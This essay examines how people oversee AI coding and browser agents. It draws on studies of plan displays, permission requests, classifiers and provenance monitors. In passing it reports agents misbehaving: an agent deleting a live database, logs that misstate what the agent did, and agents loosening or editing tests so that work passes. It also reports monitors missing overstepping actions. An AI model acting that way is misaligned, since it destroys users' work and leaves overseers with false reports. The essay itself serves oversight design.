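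Agents already produce a running commentary, and users can easily miss an announcement in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology firm use Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. Most found its commentary too long and repetitive. Some liked it when the agent changed its plan to get around an obstacle, but several wanted to see more clearly how the new plan differed from the old one.

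That request matches a design rule in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) to emphasise changes from an established baseline. The rule comes from a review of 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, who did not test whether it helps people catch more errors.

An agent should therefore announce a change separately from its commentary and keep the announcement in view until the user has dealt with it. It must also wait for an answer before taking a step that is hard to undo, because a deletion like the Cursor agent's is over before anyone can react.

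### Show the current target and the next step

An agent's plan is its closest equivalent to a cockpit display of targets and armed modes. People seem willing to intervene at the planning stage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission to act. Rejecting a plan may be the normal way to revise it, so the gap does not prove that users read plans much more carefully than permission requests.

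A plan misleads the user if the agent departs from it. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the work. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users edited an agent's plan and then oversaw the steps one by one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that taking part in planning does not lead people to trust an agent appropriately. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, but the finding is as much about people as about the model.

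An agent's descriptions of individual steps can be wrong too. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people tried three existing agents, and the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it performed. One agent listed clicking the date 4 July, but its screenshot showed 9 July selected. In the Magentic-UI study, the log showed three items added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed the log.

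Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then compared several ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who missed an error often said the process had looked reasonable. Only 12 people took part and each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

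A third study tested a new display built around the checklist. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

For agents, then, showing the target looks more useful than showing the steps. Facts about progress, such as which files have changed and which tests have passed, should come from the software's own records. An agent's next step is harder to show because it is only a forecast until the model generates it, whereas an armed autopilot mode has a known condition for engaging.

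### Keep modes few

Designers can keep an agent's permission settings few and clear, but not its strategies, because much of the agent's value lies in finding methods that nobody specified.

There is also a reason to give users more settings. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted the agent to ask before sending an email but not before searching a folder, which a separate setting for each type of action would allow. The researchers warn that people who face too many options may choose settings that are far too permissive.

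Many Claude Code users have done roughly that. By June 2026, about half of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow every command, and many more allow any Python command. Anthropic considers the two equivalent in practice because a Python program can do almost anything.

In auto mode, an AI classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions, and Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules. They apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, which creates the same problem as in Degani's cruise control example. A user who leaves auto mode to supervise more closely could get less checking because of a rule they wrote months ago and forgot.

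Since designers cannot limit an agent to a few strategies, they can instead limit what any strategy can reach. An agent that has no password for the live database cannot delete it, whatever method it chooses. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about keeping a list of things the agent must never delete, and another experimented with agents only in an isolated environment.

### Allow redirection short of shutdown

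In principle, AI agents give users more options than the all-or-nothing choice that Woods and Sarter criticised in cockpits. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists interrupting, pausing and taking over among the most practical means of oversight, and Magentic-UI lets its user take over the browser at any point.

Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found correcting an agent midway inefficient and unreliable. One said the agent did not get back on track even when given the right information, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. One possible reason is that the failed attempt stays in the agent's context and continues to influence it. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and newer agents may respond better.

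Users of Magentic-UI wanted to return to the step that had gone wrong, change it and continue from there. They also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting. Agents could do better than aircraft at letting users go back, because a pilot cannot return to the moment before a mode change and try again.

Agents could also pause at well-chosen moments so the user can correct their work. Many ask the user to check it only at the end, when one early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right, a 30-step task has a 55 per cent chance of finishing without an error. But checking every step could take as long as doing the task by hand.

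Zhou and colleagues built a model that places the checks to minimise the user's total expected time, including the time to confirm the work, find a mistake and wait while the agent redoes the later steps. In an experiment with 48 people, this schedule cut completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. The researchers used simulated agents with accuracy fixed in advance, and the schedule would save less time with a more accurate agent.

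### Do not rely on approval alone

Airline pilots in a simulator often approved unsuitable actions that the automation proposed, and users of agents do the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97 per cent. This high rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

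Anthropic tested carelessness more directly. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like the perfunctory consent that Billings feared.

Anthropic published the result as an argument for auto mode, whose classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company has an interest in that comparison, and the testers were not risking their own code. Still, the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If ordinary users behave similarly, adding human approval of every action to the classifier would provide little extra protection.

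People judge an agent's requests better when the requests explain their consequences. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

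| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

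These volunteers still caught far more than Anthropic's testers, rejecting 45 per cent of unsafe requests even with the least detailed description. But they were there to judge requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Unsafe requests are rare in ordinary work, where Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk.

Some users also avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

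A classifier is not subject to fatigue, but it still makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, does not clearly authorise overwriting its history. Automatic checks and firm limits make sense for most actions, with human approval reserved for the few that deserve a person's full attention.

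### Check the design for states users cannot tell apart

Degani and Heymann's method needs a complete list of states, so it suits an agent's settings but not its strategies. A designer could list the permission levels and events such as a rejected request or a compaction, then search for two states that look the same on screen but allow different actions. This search might have found the fault in Cursor that put the agent into acting mode after the user had refused. It would also have shown that an OpenClaw user could not see whether a session still contained the "ask first" instruction.

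Strategies need a different approach. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that traditional hazard analysis has worked best on systems that are mostly deterministic, do not learn, and pursue programmed objectives. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts identify the losses to prevent and then work out how control over them could fail. This can reveal hazards even when every component works as intended.

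In the auditor scenario, a request to send a file of totals can look identical to a request to send a file of raw invoices. Degani and Heymann looked for pairs of states like this. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that distinguishes the two requests by tracking which sources each file came from, without relying on the agent's own account. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 safe ones.

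When the monitor could block actions, one agent took an unsafe action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104. When the researchers removed the monitor's memory of earlier steps, it caught only 20 per cent of the violations that depended on those steps, down from 86 per cent. The monitor tracks the things the user wants to protect, so it doesn't need a list of the agent's strategies. But the tests used two small models, and the monitor performed worse when part of the record was missing.

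### A notice for a change of method

Suppose that an online shop displays the wrong delivery dates. A developer and a coding agent agree to repair the function that calculates them. Halfway through, the agent finds that the fault lies in a calendar library, a package of ready-made code that the function uses. It abandons the repair and prepares to replace the library. This invented notice contains what the developer needs to know:

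> At 14:20, the agent changed its method. You asked for "a repair to the delivery-date function", but it is now replacing the calendar library instead, because the library omits some public holidays and 3 of the function's 12 tests still fail after the repair. The replacement could affect 11 other files that use the library, including the one that sets refund deadlines. Four of those files have no tests. The live site still runs the old version, and the agent has changed nothing outside the project. To reverse this, you can choose "Restore 14:19", which returns every project file to its earlier state.

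The notice quotes the developer's own words, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, so that the developer can compare the change with the original request. The software can fill in the files, test results and restore point from its records. The explanation of why the method changed has to come from the model, so the developer should trust it least.

The software can also trigger the notice. If the agreement covers one file and the agent starts editing another, the edit is recorded whether or not the agent reports it. This trigger would catch an agent that edits a test instead of the function, but would miss one that changes its method without leaving the agreed file.

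Not every change in this task deserves an interruption.

| Change | Can the developer undo it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reads more of the project's files than planned | Nothing to undo | Record it in the log |
| Replaces the library in a working copy | Yes | Give notice and continue |
| Loosens a failing test | Yes, if they know about it | Ask first |
| Corrects dates in the live database | Only from a backup | Ask first |
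| Emails customers their new dates | No | Ask first |

The division matches what people in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted. They strongly wanted to approve the email to a professor, but their wish to check which file to submit for a grade averaged only 2.40 out of 5. The researchers had designed the file task to have the higher stakes. But the email reached another person and nobody could take it back, while the student could verify the agent's choice of file before submitting it. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the study cannot show which difference mattered most.

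Anthropic draws a similar line in auto mode. The agent can edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because the developer can review those edits later, but the classifier checks actions that reach outside the project. Loosening a test should be an exception, even though it is easy to undo. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, so an agent that changes a test also changes the evidence they rely on.

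The estimate below of how often such a system would interrupt assumes that the agent takes 120 steps an hour. Zhou and colleagues describe long tasks as often taking 30 steps over 10 to 30 minutes, or 60 to 180 steps an hour. The false-alarm rates for the two thresholds are the rates at which Anthropic's classifier flagged harmless actions at a cautious first stage and after a more careful second stage. The estimate also assumes that every flag stops the agent, that each decision takes 33 seconds, and that real problems are too rare to affect the count.

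| | Cautious threshold | Narrow threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless steps flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Interruptions per hour | About 10 | About one every two hours |
| Range for 60 to 180 steps an hour | 5 to 15 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Time spent deciding, per hour | 5.6 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The cautious threshold puts about 93 of every 100 dangerous actions in front of the user, and the narrow one about 83. That advantage disappears if the extra interruptions reduce the share that the user catches by more than about 11 per cent. In Anthropic's test, that share fell by about 70 per cent after 50 requests, which the cautious threshold would produce in roughly five hours. The narrow threshold would therefore probably stop more dangerous actions.

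The estimate is rough because the classifier is meant to detect dangerous actions, not changes of method, and the miss rates come from only 52 cases. In Claude Code, the agent usually looks for another route when an action is blocked, so the user sees fewer interruptions than estimated.

### Does the user answer for what they could not see?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that agents put users in much the same position as automation put pilots. Companies tell users to check the output and prevent harm, which leaves users responsible for almost all the oversight, but the products give them few effective ways to do it. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires.

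*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which Woods co-wrote, holds that only people bear responsibility for consequences and only people decide how much authority to give a machine. A user of an AI agent can therefore end up in the double bind that Woods described. Reading everything the agent does defeats the purpose of using it, but not reading it looks negligent once something has gone wrong.

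In some respects the user is worse off than a pilot, who is at least trained on the aircraft. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about shipping a feature in the programming language Go without having known it a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line but admitted to not being a good judge of Go code.

However, a pilot on final approach has only seconds to notice a wrong mode, while the user of a coding agent can usually choose to review its work before it affects anyone. Another developer in the same study reads and approves every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing how the code works. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Users who choose that mode for its speed have little reason to object when the agent acts without asking them.

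Mitchell and colleagues consider another objection, that people will learn to supervise agents just as they learned when to trust a search engine. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This reply is fair for long tasks with many actions but less convincing for short ones, where the user can still examine the whole result.

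The argument from choice works well where the user can inspect the work and undo it in time, but it fails when a deletion takes seconds or a change of method appears in neither the display nor the report. Some users also don't make the choice themselves. A company's administrator can set Claude Code's default mode for everyone, and one of the developers said that another team had set up the agent they used.

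A developer whose agent emails the wrong dates to customers still has to explain the mistake to them, as a captain has to account for a flight. But the blame may belong to the developer's employer or to the company that built the agent, if either was better placed to prevent the change.

An employer can test beforehand whether it is asking supervisors to catch errors they can't realistically catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person supervising it notices them, mainly to check whether that person's judgement has slipped. But if most competent staff miss the same planted error, the employer has good reason to blame the display or the workload before blaming the staff.
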